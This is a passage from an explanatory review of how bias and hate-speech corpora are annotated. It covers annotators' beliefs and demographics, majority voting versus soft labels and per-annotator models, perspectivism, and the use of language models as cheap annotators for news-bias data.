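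Annotators' beliefs could also influence classifiers trained on their labels. Sap and colleagues compared the racism ratings with scores from Perspective, a widely used toxicity detector. For anti-Black posts, Perspective's scores correlated at 0.29 with the ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs and at 0.17 with the ratings of those who scored low. This is weak evidence at most, because both correlations are low, the difference between them narrowly missed statistical significance, and toxicity isn't the same as racism.

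### What annotators think of the target

Davani, Atari and colleagues (2021), in *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes*, looked at annotators' opinions of the groups that posts are about. They had 857 Americans, about half of them Democrats and half Republicans, rate a typical member of eight groups, including women, Muslims, Jews and liberals. They combined ratings of friendliness, helpfulness and violence into a warmth score, and used a rating of intelligence as the competence score. The participants then read seven posts about each group, all of which earlier annotators had disagreed about, and marked the ones they considered hate speech.

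Participants gave 3% more hate labels to posts about a group for each additional point at which they rated that group's competence on an eight-point scale. From the lowest rating to the highest, the increase in labels is about 23%, which is less than one extra post for somebody who would otherwise mark three of the seven posts as hateful. Participants also disagreed less with others about groups they considered competent. How warm they considered a group made no detectable difference. Davani and colleagues suggest that people tend to overlook attacks on groups they consider incompetent.

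The result may depend on who passed the quality checks. Davani and colleagues recruited 1,228 people and excluded 371, partly by checking whether participants recognised two openly hateful posts. But such a check can also remove careful readers who see nothing hateful in an attack on a particular group. The researchers repeated their analyses with everyone included, which is good practice for any project that screens annotators this way.

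To connect stereotypes with classifiers, Davani and colleagues used a corpus of 27,665 posts that 18 trained research assistants had labelled. Nobody had measured the assistants' beliefs, so the researchers used word statistics to estimate how closely each group is associated with warmth and competence in English. The assistants disagreed more about posts that mentioned groups with low scores. A classifier trained on their majority labels also made more errors on these posts, both flagging harmless ones and missing hateful ones. This is weaker evidence than the paper's title suggests. Posts about these groups may just be harder to judge, which would explain the disagreement and the errors even if the annotators held no stereotypes.

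Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2025), in *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, studied combinations of annotator and target in a larger corpus, with 135,556 labels from 8,472 crowd workers. For each combination, such as male annotators and gay targets, they compared the annotator group's labels with other workers' labels for the same posts. The labels differed significantly in 900 of 1,950 combinations, at a fairly lenient threshold of 0.1. Teenagers, young adults, atheists and people with doctorates generally flagged less hate than others, while older people and religious people flagged more.

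People might be expected to react most strongly to hate against their own group. Ten of the 29 groups that the researchers could test did flag more of it than outsiders, but six flagged less, and the other 13 showed no significant difference. Most of the differences were mild by this measure:

intensity = (labels where the group saw more hate − labels where it saw less) / all labels that differed

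When men labelled posts about gay people and their label differed from other workers', the men's label was stricter about 87% of the time (an intensity of 0.74), although men flagged less hate than others overall.

Giorgi and colleagues call these differences over- and underestimation, but they acknowledge that they have no correct answers to compare the labels with. Some of the most striking results rest on a few hundred labels. Workers labelled about 17 posts each on average, so that many labels can come from a dozen or so people. One person's unusual views could look like a difference between groups.

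### Group averages and individual people

Some researchers have recruited annotators to compare groups. POPQUORN includes offensiveness ratings of 1,500 Reddit comments by 262 annotators, who also gave their age, gender, race and education. In one part of DICES, about 100 people judged the safety of the same 350 conversations with AI systems, so differences between groups can't come from reading different texts. D3CODE compares judgements of offensiveness across cultures.

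In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculated how much of annotators' disagreement about a text is associated with any single attribute, such as gender or age.

| Corpus | Average labels per text | Most that one attribute explains |
|---|---|---|
| DICES | 81.0 | 1.7% |
| D3CODE | 32.6 | 6.2% |
| POPQUORN | 8.7 | 2.6% |

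They also compared pairs of annotators. Overall, two annotators gave the same label 63% to 71% of the time, depending on the corpus. Being in the same demographic group changed this rate by at most 3.1 percentage points.

It would be easy to conclude that backgrounds hardly matter, but a small share of the variation can go with a large difference between groups. Suppose that equal numbers of tenants and homeowners read the sentence about the landlords' donations, and that 60% of the tenants and 40% of the homeowners call it slanted. For two equal groups on either side of 50%, the share of variation that membership explains is the square of the gap:

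0.20² = 0.04, or 4%

A gap of 20 points, which most people would call large, explains only 4% of the variation. Two tenants would agree 52% of the time, while a tenant and a homeowner would agree 48% of the time. By the same formula, an attribute that explains 6.2% of the variation corresponds to a gap of about 25 points.

If someone uses the average to guess what a particular tenant thinks, the guess "slanted" will be wrong 40% of the time. Inferring a person's view from the average of their group is known as the ecological fallacy. The average is correct, and a newspaper can use it to predict how tenants as a group will read the sentence, but it reveals little about the particular tenant labelling the text.

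### Predicting what a person will answer

If backgrounds shaped labels strongly, a program given an annotator's background should predict that person's labels better than one given only the text. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, using 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 annotators. Their basic model had a separate output layer for every annotator, which learned that person's habits. A second version added a layer for each group, such as annotators aged 25 to 34. A third had the same layers as the second, but the researchers shuffled the annotators between the groups at random.

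For women, the macro F1 score was 62.2 with the basic model, 62.3 with the real groups and 62.4 with the shuffled ones. The results for age, education and sexual orientation were similar, and no difference was significant. This may be because the model already included information about each individual, so the group could add little. Orlikowski and colleagues also point out that they tested one attribute at a time, and that most of the comments weren't chosen to be about those groups.

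A second test addresses some of these points. In *Beyond Demographics* (2025), Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues combined five datasets with 147,297 labels from 2,614 annotators, covering intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, the safety of AI conversations, and sentiment. They trained a language model, Llama 3 8B, to predict each annotator's labels. Some versions received only the text, while others also received the annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an identification number, or both.

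For new texts labeled by annotators whose other labels the model had seen, the four attributes improved its predictions a little. The identification number improved them much more, and adding the attributes to it brought no further gain. For new annotators, neither the attributes nor the number helped noticeably. This is unsurprising for the number, which was not in the training data, but the attributes should have helped if the model had learned how, say, older women tend to label.

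The researchers then found that the gains from using attributes came mainly from annotators whose combination of attributes was unique in the test data. If only one annotator is a Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, that description identifies her, and the model can use it to link her to the labels she gave other texts. There was no consistent gain for combinations that many annotators shared.

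This name-tag effect matters when interpreting later, more favourable results. In *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) argue that single attributes are too coarse and that models should use many at once, including political ideology. On a hate-speech dataset, their best model predicted individual labels with an F1 score of 0.725, compared with 0.608 for a model that had a separate output for each annotator and no demographic information. On toxicity data from the same source as the 2023 study, the scores were 0.645 and 0.543. They argue that separate outputs work badly when each person has labelled only about 20 texts, and that this explains why the 2023 study found no benefit.

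That criticism seems fair. But Zhang and Çöltekin split their data by text rather than by annotator, and their published counts imply that all but about one of the 2,263 annotators in the hate-speech test were also in the training data. In the toxicity test, at least two thirds were. Seven or eight attributes together identify many people almost uniquely, so the model could have recognised individuals instead of learning about groups.

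Cai and Zafarani (2026), in *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, avoided this problem. They made 1,400 random splits of the corpus that Giorgi and colleagues used, always keeping both the test comments and the test annotators out of training. Demographic information helped most when annotators largely agreed about the training comments and disagreed about the test comments. This makes sense because consistent training labels make a pattern easier to learn, and when annotators agree about a test comment, there are no differences between them for demographics to explain. More training data also helped, as did having the same combinations of attributes in the training data.

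The gain was small even under good conditions. In one favourable example, real demographic information raised the AUC from 64.7 to 66.0, while shuffled information lowered it slightly. (AUC is the probability, here as a percentage, that a model ranks a randomly chosen hateful example above a randomly chosen harmless one.) In an unfavourable example, the AUC didn't change. Demographics therefore help somewhat in predicting new people's answers, but not enough to predict a particular person's answer with any confidence.

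Cai and Zafarani also found that much of the useful disagreement involved the answer "unclear". When they removed that answer to get yes-or-no labels, the median disagreement fell to 7.7% of its previous level, and disagreement about the test comments no longer predicted whether demographics would help. Anyone who wants to study differences between groups should therefore keep a middle option, even if the final corpus has only two labels.

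Wang and colleagues think that researchers have underestimated demographics by testing them on individuals. They describe a label as the sum of three parts:

label = average view of the text + typical deviation of the person's group + the person's own deviation

The third part is large and demographics can't explain it. But if a researcher averages the labels of *n* people, the random variation from this part shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, while the group's deviation stays. In their tests with prompted language models, describing the annotator barely changed balanced accuracy for individual labels (0.587 without the description, 0.588 with it), but it cut the mean squared error for the average over all of a text's annotators from 0.191 to 0.128.

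The argument about averages is sound, but the second improvement may have a less interesting cause. A model given only the text will tend to give the same answer for every annotator, so its average will usually be close to 0 or 1, although real annotators are often divided. Any variation in the descriptions could move the average toward the middle. Running the same test with shuffled descriptions, as in the 2023 study, would separate this effect from knowledge about groups.

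Demographics may be the wrong facts to collect. Orlikowski and colleagues cite a study of sexism labels in which attitudes to the subject mattered more, which fits the findings of Sap and colleagues. Hettiachchi and colleagues likewise found links with sexist beliefs but not with gender. More information isn't always better, though. In *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms*, Henderson, Omoomi and colleagues (2025) used Reddit users' other comments to predict how they would judge strangers' behaviour. Five comments on similar situations gave an accuracy of 71.4%, compared with 67.1% for five random ones, and adding more similar comments didn't help. Even 71.4% is barely better than predicting "not at fault" every time, since about 70% of verdicts were "not at fault".

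### Politics and slanted news

In the 2026 experiment by Wessel and colleagues, political orientation shifted ratings of slanted news by less than 0.10 points. The 0.10 limit comes from an equivalence test, which checks whether an effect is small enough to ignore. One would expect more disagreement if conservatives and liberals rate racist posts differently.

Participants placed themselves on a scale from 0 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), and Wessel and colleagues don't state whether the 0.10 limit applies to one step on that scale or to the whole of it. The limit is less reassuring if it applies to one step, which would be the usual reading in a model that treats orientation as a continuous scale. It would then allow a difference of up to 0.7 points between the two ends, almost as much as the largest effect of changing the definition (0.80). The real effect was probably well below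 the limit, because the definitions accounted for virtually all the variation that the models explained. But that only rules out a large overall difference in how much bias liberals and conservatives see.

When people react to news in opposite directions, even strong reactions can cancel out overall. One example is the hostile media effect, in which partisans on both sides tend to see the same report as biased against them. In a 1985 experiment, Vallone, Ross and Lepper showed students television news about a massacre in Beirut. Pro-Israeli students found the coverage biased against Israel, and pro-Arab students found it biased in Israel's favour.

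Opposite reactions could disappear from the 2026 results in two ways. The first is that they cancel out across articles, since the experiment included outlets on both sides. Suppose that readers see more bias in articles from the other side:

| | Left-leaning article | Right-leaning article | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal reader | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Conservative reader | 5 | 3 | 4 |

The two readers differ by two points on each article, but their averages are identical, so a test of orientation alone would show no effect. Detecting this pattern would require testing whether the effect of orientation depends on the outlet's leaning. Wessel and colleagues recorded both but report no such test.

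The second possibility is that the question hides the disagreement. Participants rated whether an article was politically biased, not which side it favoured. If a liberal and a conservative both find a balanced report unfair to their own side, both may answer 5, and their ratings will match even though they disagree about which side the article favours.

The alpha of 0.56 for political bias is some evidence against strong cancellation, since alpha should be lower if liberals and conservatives often differed by two points, as in the table. This doesn't rule out weaker cancellation, and it has no bearing on the second possibility, which would raise alpha. Some of BASIL's annotators marked policies they disliked as negative bias, which shows that political reactions can affect labels even when annotators have careful instructions.

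So the experiment doesn't show that politics is irrelevant to labelling news. Corpus makers can avoid both problems by recording annotators' political views and asking them both whether a passage is biased and whom it favours or harms. They can then compare how annotators on each side label reports that favour their own side and reports that favour their opponents.

### What a diverse pool can fix

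The best reason to recruit different kinds of annotators is to find blind spots that a uniform group would share. If only homeowners annotate the sentence about the landlords' donations, nobody will find out whether tenants read it differently, or by how much. A corpus meant to describe the public's views also needs a representative pool to get the average right, because adding annotators from one group only measures that group's view more precisely.

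Recruiting a few people from each group, however, reveals little about what the group thinks of a particular text. If opinion is evenly divided, a researcher needs about 96 people from a group to estimate, within ten percentage points and with 95% confidence, what share of it finds a text biased (1.96² × 0.25 / 0.10²). The second study by Sap and colleagues had two Black raters per post, too few to represent what Black Americans think of that post. But the researchers were looking for patterns across hundreds of posts, which takes far fewer labels for each one. A corpus maker who infers a whole group's view from one annotator's label makes an error related to the ecological fallacy.

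Balancing age, gender and race also doesn't guarantee a variety of beliefs. A pool could match the census on all three and still consist mostly of people who agree about landlords. Asking annotators about their beliefs directly takes little effort. Sap and colleagues used one question per attitude in their second study, and they recommend that corpus makers report such scores along with the labels. For news about a rent bill, useful questions might be whether annotators rent or own their homes and what they think of rent control. It is better to ask after the labelling, as the first study did, since questions about rent control could make annotators look for slant. Corpus makers who publish annotators' attributes should use broad categories, because a detailed combination can identify someone.

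Greater diversity among annotators can even make labels less valid. Adding people who score high on racist beliefs would make a pool more representative of the public, but based on Sap and colleagues' figures, it would also lower the racism ratings of anti-Black posts. Including these people is correct for a descriptive corpus but a mistake for a prescriptive one, because some of them would apply their own opinions instead of the definition. Some makers of hate-speech corpora have chosen crowd workers for their liberal views, which avoids this problem but risks leaving out people who would object to an overly broad label. Whomever they recruit, makers still have to decide which kind of corpus to build.

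Making the group of annotators more diverse also doesn't give them information that the task leaves out. For example, neither tenants nor homeowners can tell from the sentence alone whether the tenants' union also gave money.

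## Combining the labels or keeping the disagreement

A varied pool of annotators is of little use if merging their labels removes the variety. Most corpus makers reduce the labels for each text to a single gold label. They could instead publish disaggregated labels, which keep each annotator's label separate, and let others decide how to combine them.

### What a majority vote records

The outcome of a majority vote can depend heavily on who happens to be on the panel. Suppose a news report describes a district with a phrase that its residents take as a slight. In an invented pool of annotators, 70% recognise the slight with a probability of 0.3. The other 30%, perhaps because they grew up in such a district, recognise it with a probability of 0.8. For an annotator drawn at random, the probability is:

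0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.45

A panel of three calls the report biased if exactly two members recognise the slight, which can happen in three ways, or if all three do:

3 × 0.45² × 0.55 + 0.45³ ≈ 0.43

| Panel of three drawn from | Chance that one annotator recognises the slight | Chance that the majority label is "biased" |
|---|---|---|
| The whole pool | 0.45 | 43% |
| Only the 70% who usually miss it | 0.30 | 22% |
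| Only the 30% who usually see it | 0.80 | 90% |

Hiring more annotators from the same pool doesn't help. A random panel of 101 would call the report biased only about 16% of the time, because the average annotator is a little more likely to miss the slight than to see it. The labels would be more reliable, but they would usually be "unbiased".

The problem with small panels is inconsistency. If 100 reports contain the same slight, random panels of three will label about 43 of them biased and 57 unbiased. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) points out that a classifier then has to learn from contradictory labels for similar texts, even if every annotator was consistent.

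Some methods give more weight to annotators who seem reliable. Xu and Jurgens trace them to a procedure that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. It starts with provisional labels, uses them to estimate how often each annotator makes each kind of mistake, revises the labels using those estimates, and repeats these steps until the results barely change. This makes sense if each question has one right answer and annotators make mistakes independently of one another. In the example, the 30% disagree with the rest so often that the procedure would probably treat them as people who see bias where there is none and give their "biased" labels less weight.

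When annotators use a rating scale, dataset makers often average the ratings. If five annotators rate an article 1, 1, 1, 6 and 6, the average is 3, the same as if all five had chosen 3. Anyone who sees only the average can't tell whether the annotators agreed.

### Settling disputes by discussion

In adjudication, an expert settles the disputed labels or the annotators discuss them until they agree, as BASIL's did. Unlike a vote, a discussion lets one person who knows what a phrase means tell the others. The chance that a random panel of three includes someone who recognises the slight is 83% (1 − 0.55³). The share of "biased" labels would rise from 43% to 83% if that person always convinced the others, but would stay at 43% if a lone dissenter always gave in. A confident annotator can also talk the others into a mistaken reading, so it matters whether the dataset's makers record the arguments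 as well as the outcome.

In *From Noise to Nuance*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2025) compare the practice in 101 papers on subjective annotation with qualitative analysis in the social sciences, where researchers discuss their disagreements and revise their categories as they go. They recommend asking annotators to explain their labels and letting them add their own. This would let annotators report kinds of bias the dataset's makers hadn't thought of. But annotators would need more pay for the extra work, and if the categories changed halfway through, somebody would have to relabel the earlier texts.

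### Keeping the shares

A soft label is the share of annotators who chose each answer. If two out of three call a text biased, its soft label is 0.67 for "biased" and 0.33 for "unbiased". Training penalises the classifier for the distance between its predicted probabilities and these shares, so it learns to make less confident predictions about texts that divided the annotators. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that training on a single label per text forces a model to express false confidence about ambiguous cases.

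For the report with the slight, a soft label based on the whole pool would be 0.45. Users could see from it that nearly half the annotators object, but not which ones. The label would also be 0.45 if every annotator had the same 45% chance of recognising the slight, and then there would be no group with special knowledge to consult. To distinguish the two cases, researchers need labels from the same people on many texts.

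Soft labels from small panels are also inaccurate. The true share for the report is 0.45, but three annotators would give it a soft label of 0 about 17% of the time and 1 about 9% of the time. Getting reliably within ten percentage points would again take about 100 annotators.

### Predicting each annotator

A model can also learn to predict what each annotator would say and leave the merging until last. Xu and Jurgens trace this idea back to work on machine translation from 2013, but the best-known version for hate speech comes from Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues. They used the same 18 research assistants' labels as the study of annotators' stereotypes, about three per post, and compared three designs with an ordinary classifier trained on majority labels:

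- The ensemble trains a separate model on each annotator's labels.
- The multi-label model has a single final layer that produces one answer per annotator.
- The multi-task model also shares most of its layers, which learn from all the posts, but gives each annotator a final layer of their own.

Each design then takes a majority vote over its 18 predicted labels. The table shows how well the results match the real majority labels. Precision is the share of posts marked as hateful whose real majority label was hateful, and recall is the share of hateful posts that the model marked as hateful.

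| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 49.5 | 68.8 | 57.3 | 20.5 min |
| Ensemble | 64.0 | 46.1 | 53.5 | 158.4 min |
| Multi-label | 66.0 | 50.2 | 56.9 | 22.8 min |
| Multi-task | 59.0 | 60.0 | 59.5 | 22.3 min |

The multi-task model had the best F1 score, but only because it raised fewer false alarms. It missed 40% of the hateful posts, compared with 31% for the model trained on majority labels, which makes it the worse choice if the main concern is bias that goes unnoticed.

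The separate predictions are more useful for finding doubtful cases. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues measured how divided the 18 predicted labels were:

division = share predicted "hateful" × share predicted "not hateful"

The division averaged 0.049 when the model's final answer was right, about what one dissenter among 18 produces. It averaged 0.170 when the answer was wrong, about what four dissenters produce. A "not hateful" answer with many dissenters was especially likely to be wrong. A moderator could therefore have people check those posts, or treat them as hateful.

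The method needs many labels from each annotator. On a corpus labelled for emotions by 82 annotators, the multi-task model beat the ordinary one for only two of six emotions. After the researchers removed 29 annotators who had each labelled fewer than 1,000 texts, the multi-task model did better for four, though the differences were mostly small compared with the variation between runs.

### Grouping annotators who agree

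In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) deal with this shortage of labels by grouping annotators. They calculate Cohen's kappa for each pair of annotators on the texts both labelled. A clustering algorithm then sorts annotators with high agreement into groups, usually three. A majority vote within each group decides its label for a text, and a model learns to predict the groups' labels instead of those of individuals. The method needs only anonymous annotator IDs, so researchers don't have to ask annotators about their background.

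The study covers 40 datasets in 18 languages, on sentiment, emotion and hate speech. Grouping the annotators was possible in only 15 of them, because in most of the others the same few people had labelled every text. A multi-task model that predicted the labels of groups scored higher than one that predicted the labels of individuals on 11 of the 15 datasets and lower on four. The group model also beat the model trained on majority labels on all 15, sometimes by more than 35 points.

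The largest of these gains are misleading. On sentiment in Mozambican Portuguese, the model trained on majority labels had a macro F1 score of 26.5, exactly what a model would score by calling every text neutral, since 66% of the texts are neutral. The scores for sentiment in Nigerian Pidgin and hate speech in English are also almost what a model would get by always giving the most common label. The models trained on majority labels had apparently learned almost nothing in these three datasets, so we can infer little about majority voting from them. In the other 12, the gain ranged from 0.3 to 20 points and was below four points in half of them.

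Grouping annotators might well separate the 30% who recognise the slight from the rest, if they had labelled enough of the same texts. But Belay and colleagues then take a majority vote over the groups and score it against ordinary majority labels, so a group that notices what others miss could still be outvoted two to one. Makers who want to know what such a group notices would have to report its predictions separately.

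### Where hateful begins

HateXplain is a corpus of 20,148 social media posts, each labelled by three crowd workers as hateful, offensive or normal. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) looked at where these workers disagreed. In the test set, 950 posts had no unanimous label. For 405 of them (42.6%), the workers disagreed only over whether the post was hateful or offensive.

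Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is concentrated at this line, but the concentration is modest. The line accounts for 42.6% of disputed posts, compared with a third if disputes were spread evenly over the three possible pairs of labels. In the other 57.4%, at least one worker had seen nothing wrong with the post, so disputes over whether a post was objectionable at all were more common.

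Workers might also disagree because they misread posts. To test this, Muhumuza and colleagues used the words workers highlighted to justify their labels. For each pair of workers, they divided the number of words both had highlighted by the number at least one had highlighted. Among pairs who disagreed on whether a post was hateful or offensive, this overlap was at least 0.5 in 58.2% of cases, and some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. This suggests that they noticed the same thing but judged its severity differently. It doesn't rule out carelessness, because a worker in a hurry could highlight the obvious slur and pick either label.

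The researchers then trained three versions of BERT, a small language model from 2018. One learned from majority labels and another from soft labels. The third had a separate final layer for each of 106 annotators and averaged the layers' predictions.

| Training | Accuracy on unanimous posts | Accuracy on disputed posts | Gap in points | Confidence when wrong about hateful/offensive disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
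| Majority labels | 80.1% | 57.9% | 22.2 | 0.710 |
| Soft labels | 80.2% | 57.7% | 22.5 | 0.648 |
| Separate annotators | 82.6% | 54.5% | 28.1 | 0.495 |

Accuracy fell on disputed posts by about 22 points for majority and soft labels, and by 28 points for separate annotators. Muhumuza and colleagues infer that no training method can recover the lost accuracy and that the annotation has to change, for example by replacing the categories with a scale of harm from 1 to 5.

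This goes further than the results allow, because accuracy here means agreement with the majority label. When a panel splits two to one, its own members match the majority only two times in three, so a model could hardly be expected to reach 80%. The test is also unsuited to soft labels. If a model correctly predicts that 60% of readers would call a post offensive, but two of the three workers happened to call it hateful, the prediction counts as an error. The soft labels and separate annotators did reduce overconfidence. The model trained on majority labels was much surer of its mistakes, which supports the argument about false confidence in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*.

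A five-point scale would let annotators record degrees of harm, but it wouldn't remove the dispute. A platform that deletes hateful posts would still have to decide whether to delete at 3 or at 4.

### Competitions for predicting disagreement

The Learning with Disagreements shared tasks are competitions in which teams build models from the same disaggregated labels. The 2021 edition mostly covered tasks such as classifying images, where annotators' values matter little. The 2023 edition covered misogyny, hate speech and offensive language, and 30 groups submitted predictions. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports that 15 teams took part in the latest edition. That edition covered irony, sarcasm, paraphrases and whether one sentence follows from another, so its results apply to bias only by analogy.

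The 2025 teams had to predict soft labels, individual annotators' labels, or both. The three best teams all predicted the individual labels first and calculated the soft labels from those. One of these teams (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025, *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*) gave a large language model examples of each annotator's earlier labels and asked it to label new texts as that person would. The winning team used the same approach and found that the earlier labels helped a great deal and that demographic information made almost no difference, as one would expect from the studies of annotators' backgrounds.

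Individual annotators' labels were still hard to predict when there were many annotators. On the irony dataset, which had 506, the winning team got 28.9% of the individual labels wrong, compared with 31.6% for always giving the most common answer. No other team did significantly better than that baseline. The best results came from two small datasets in which the same four people had labelled nearly everything and explained their labels. On one of these, the best team's error rate was 12.4%, compared with 34.5% for the most common answer. An explanation can reveal the label, though, so these results may not carry over to texts without explanations.

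The winner's soft labels for irony differed from the real ones by about 21 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for a baseline that gave every text the same soft label. Part of the remaining error arises because each irony text had only about five labels. If readers as a whole are evenly divided over whether a text is ironic, the share of five readers who call it ironic will differ from 50% by 19 points on average, and no model can predict in which direction.

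All the annotators in the test had also appeared in the training data, so the competition doesn't show whether a model can predict how new annotators would label text.

### The case for perspectivism

Perspectivism is the position that differing labels on subjective matters should be kept and modelled rather than settled by majority vote. Khurana and colleagues distinguish a weak form, which keeps several perspectives in the data, from a strong form, which also reflects them in the model's output.

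*The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) argues that people who treat disagreement as noise confuse two meanings of "bias". An annotator whose labels are far from the average is statistically biased but not necessarily prejudiced. Somebody from the district in the example may know more about the phrase than the others, in which case the average is wrong. The paper also cites evidence that merged labels agree disproportionately with white annotators.

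*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of annotation practice, claims that majority voting typically favours a Western, white, male perspective. This must depend on who is in the annotator pool, because a majority vote favours the largest group of like-minded annotators.

There is some evidence that keeping the disagreement also makes classifiers fairer. Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Human Label Variation and Model Fairness*, compared majority labels with several methods that keep the disagreement and found that these methods improved fairness in some configurations but not in general.

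### Objections and replies

Some disagreement is just error, and preserving it would mean treating mistakes as opinions. People contradict their own earlier labels about a quarter of the time. Perspectivists reply that dataset makers can look for errors without penalising dissent. Fleisig and colleagues suggest including a few texts on which no reasonable person could disagree, and checking whether annotators give the same text the same label twice. For one of the datasets in the 2025 competition, four annotators explained their labels for 500 items, and in a second round judged whether each label and explanation was valid. If an annotator rejected their own earlier explanation, the label was probably a mistake. These checks take time and money, but removing everyone who disagrees with the majority would also remove the people who recognise slights that the majority misses.

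Another objection to keeping the disagreement is that a prejudiced annotator's view shouldn't count as much as anyone else's. In Sap and colleagues' studies, people with racist beliefs gave anti-Black posts lower ratings for racism. If a corpus presents their labels as one perspective among many, the racism in such posts could seem open to debate.

However, keeping a label doesn't require giving it equal weight, as an ordinary majority vote does. Fleisig and colleagues want makers to state whose judgement counts, on a spectrum from asking everyone to asking only those who know the subject, and to set limits on acceptable disagreement. For example, people may reasonably label a painting of a bird as "painting" or "bird", but not as "cat". A guideline for bias could similarly count any claim that a group is inferior as biased, but let annotators disagree about milder cases. This is a good answer,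 but it concedes a lot to the objection, because makers who set such limits are imposing a view, and perspectivism alone gives them no basis for choosing which one.

Critics also point out that a deployed system has to decide. A website either hides a comment or shows it. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) notes that measures based on soft labels show how well a model's probabilities match human opinion, not whether its decisions are any good. But a soft label can still lead to better decisions than a majority label, because different uses call for different thresholds. Suppose that every reader who would disagree with the decision counts as a cost, either of a false alarm or of a miss. It is then best to flag a text if the share of readers who find it biased is above this threshold:

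threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

For a tool that suggests a second look to an editor, a miss might be four times as bad as a false alarm. The threshold is then 1/5, and the tool should flag the report with the slight, whose share is 0.45. For a system that deletes texts automatically, a false alarm might be four times as bad as a miss. The threshold is then 4/5, and the report should stay up. With only the majority label of "unbiased", both systems would treat the report the same way. Somebody still has to decide how bad each error is, but other people can see and dispute that decision.

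A system could also adapt to each user instead of choosing one answer for everybody. Fleisig and colleagues doubt that this solves the problem, because the system's makers then have to decide when personalising is appropriate. A bias detector that flags only what its user already distrusts wouldn't be much help.

The hardest objection to answer is that most corpora have too few labels per text. A soft label of 0.33 may mean only that one of three annotators was careless. Such errors matter little to researchers who study patterns over many texts, but for a single text the only remedy is more annotators. A corpus builder who can pay for 9,000 labels could have three people label 3,000 texts, or 100 people label 90. As a compromise, three people could label 2,000 texts, and the builder could then collect 30 more labels for each of 100 of those texts, chosen at random. Comparing the two sets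 of labels for those 100 texts would show how reliable the three-person labels are.

This matters less for a prescriptive corpus, whose makers want one answer, but separate labels still help them find gaps in the guideline.

### What a corpus has to release

Nobody can recover individual votes from a published gold label. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues noted in 2021 that most corpora with several annotators per text contained only merged labels or percentages. More separate labels are available now, and *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* comes with a list of datasets that have them. To let others combine the labels differently, makers need to release:

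- Every label with an anonymous number for the annotator who gave it. Without the numbers, users can calculate soft labels but can't model or group annotators.
- The labels from before any discussion, as well as the final ones, so that users can see what the discussion changed.
- The annotators' reasons or highlighted words, if the makers collected them, which help to separate mistakes from differences of opinion.
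- How the makers recruited annotators, how many there were, and how many texts each one labelled. A few very active people can dominate a corpus without anyone noticing.
- Whose labels the makers removed, and why. Otherwise, users can't tell whether a quality check also removed a minority view.
- The guideline and any limits on acceptable disagreement.
- Information about annotators' backgrounds and beliefs that is relevant to the task, where they have agreed to its release.

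The 2025 competition's data format is one that others could use. Its files list each text's separate labels and annotator numbers alongside the majority and soft labels, so people who want a single answer can still get one. Information about the annotators is in a separate file.

Releasing more information also puts annotators' privacy at risk. A person's labels on hundreds of political or hateful texts reveal a good deal about their opinions, and in a small pool of annotators a colleague may be able to guess whose labels they are. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues recommend anonymising the labels and obtaining consent. Dataset makers need to ask for consent before the work begins, so that annotators can refuse to let strangers study their individual answers.

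## Using language models as annotators

Corpus makers make many compromises in human annotation to save money, such as showing annotators single sentences, collecting only three labels per text and trying only one definition. A language model can label tens of thousands of texts cheaply, under as many definitions as researchers want to write. But researchers still use human labels to choose the model, instruct it and check its answers, so the limits of those labels can also affect the model's labels.

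### A news corpus labelled by models

In *The Promises and Pitfalls of LLM Annotations in Dataset Labeling*, Horych, Mandl and colleagues (2025) had language models label each sentence of a news corpus for lexical bias. They tested 13 models on BABE's training sentences and picked three small ones that anyone can download: Zephyr 7B Beta, OpenChat 3.5 and Llama 2 13B. GPT-4 Turbo matched BABE's labels much better but was too expensive.

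The researchers took sentences from outlets across the political spectrum and used an existing classifier to select a set in which about half were likely to be biased. For each sentence, the prompt included up to eight similar sentences from BABE with their human labels and explanations written by GPT-4. The three models labelled 64,712 sentences by majority vote, and the researchers kept 48,330 so that both labels were equally common. Paying students to label all 64,712 at BABE's rate, about €1.90 for five labels per sentence, would have cost roughly €123,000.

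Horych and colleagues then trained one classifier on the labels made by language models and another of the same type on BABE's human labels. The table compares them on BABE's test sentences and on BASIL, a dataset neither was trained on. MCC measures the correlation between a classifier's answers and the gold labels, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than guessing.

| Test | Measure | Trained on 34,000 model-made labels | Trained on 3,000 human labels |
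|---|---|---|---|
| BABE | Precision | 0.875 | 0.916 |
| | Recall | 0.814 | 0.772 |
| | MCC | 0.662 | 0.678 |
| BASIL | Precision | 0.171 | 0.169 |
| | Recall | 0.502 | 0.384 |
| | MCC | 0.205 | 0.174 |

The classifiers performed about equally well on BABE, even though one had been trained on other sentences from the same corpus. The model-made labels worked partly because there were so many of them. Training on only 3,000 of them lowered the MCC on BABE to 0.638, so each human label was more useful for training.

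Both classifiers did badly on BASIL, where annotators found no lexical bias in about five in six of the sentences the classifiers flagged. Horych and colleagues noticed that many of these sentences had informational bias instead. One possible reason is that BASIL's annotators often labelled quotations as informational bias, while a classifier may flag a sentence for any loaded word, whoever said it.

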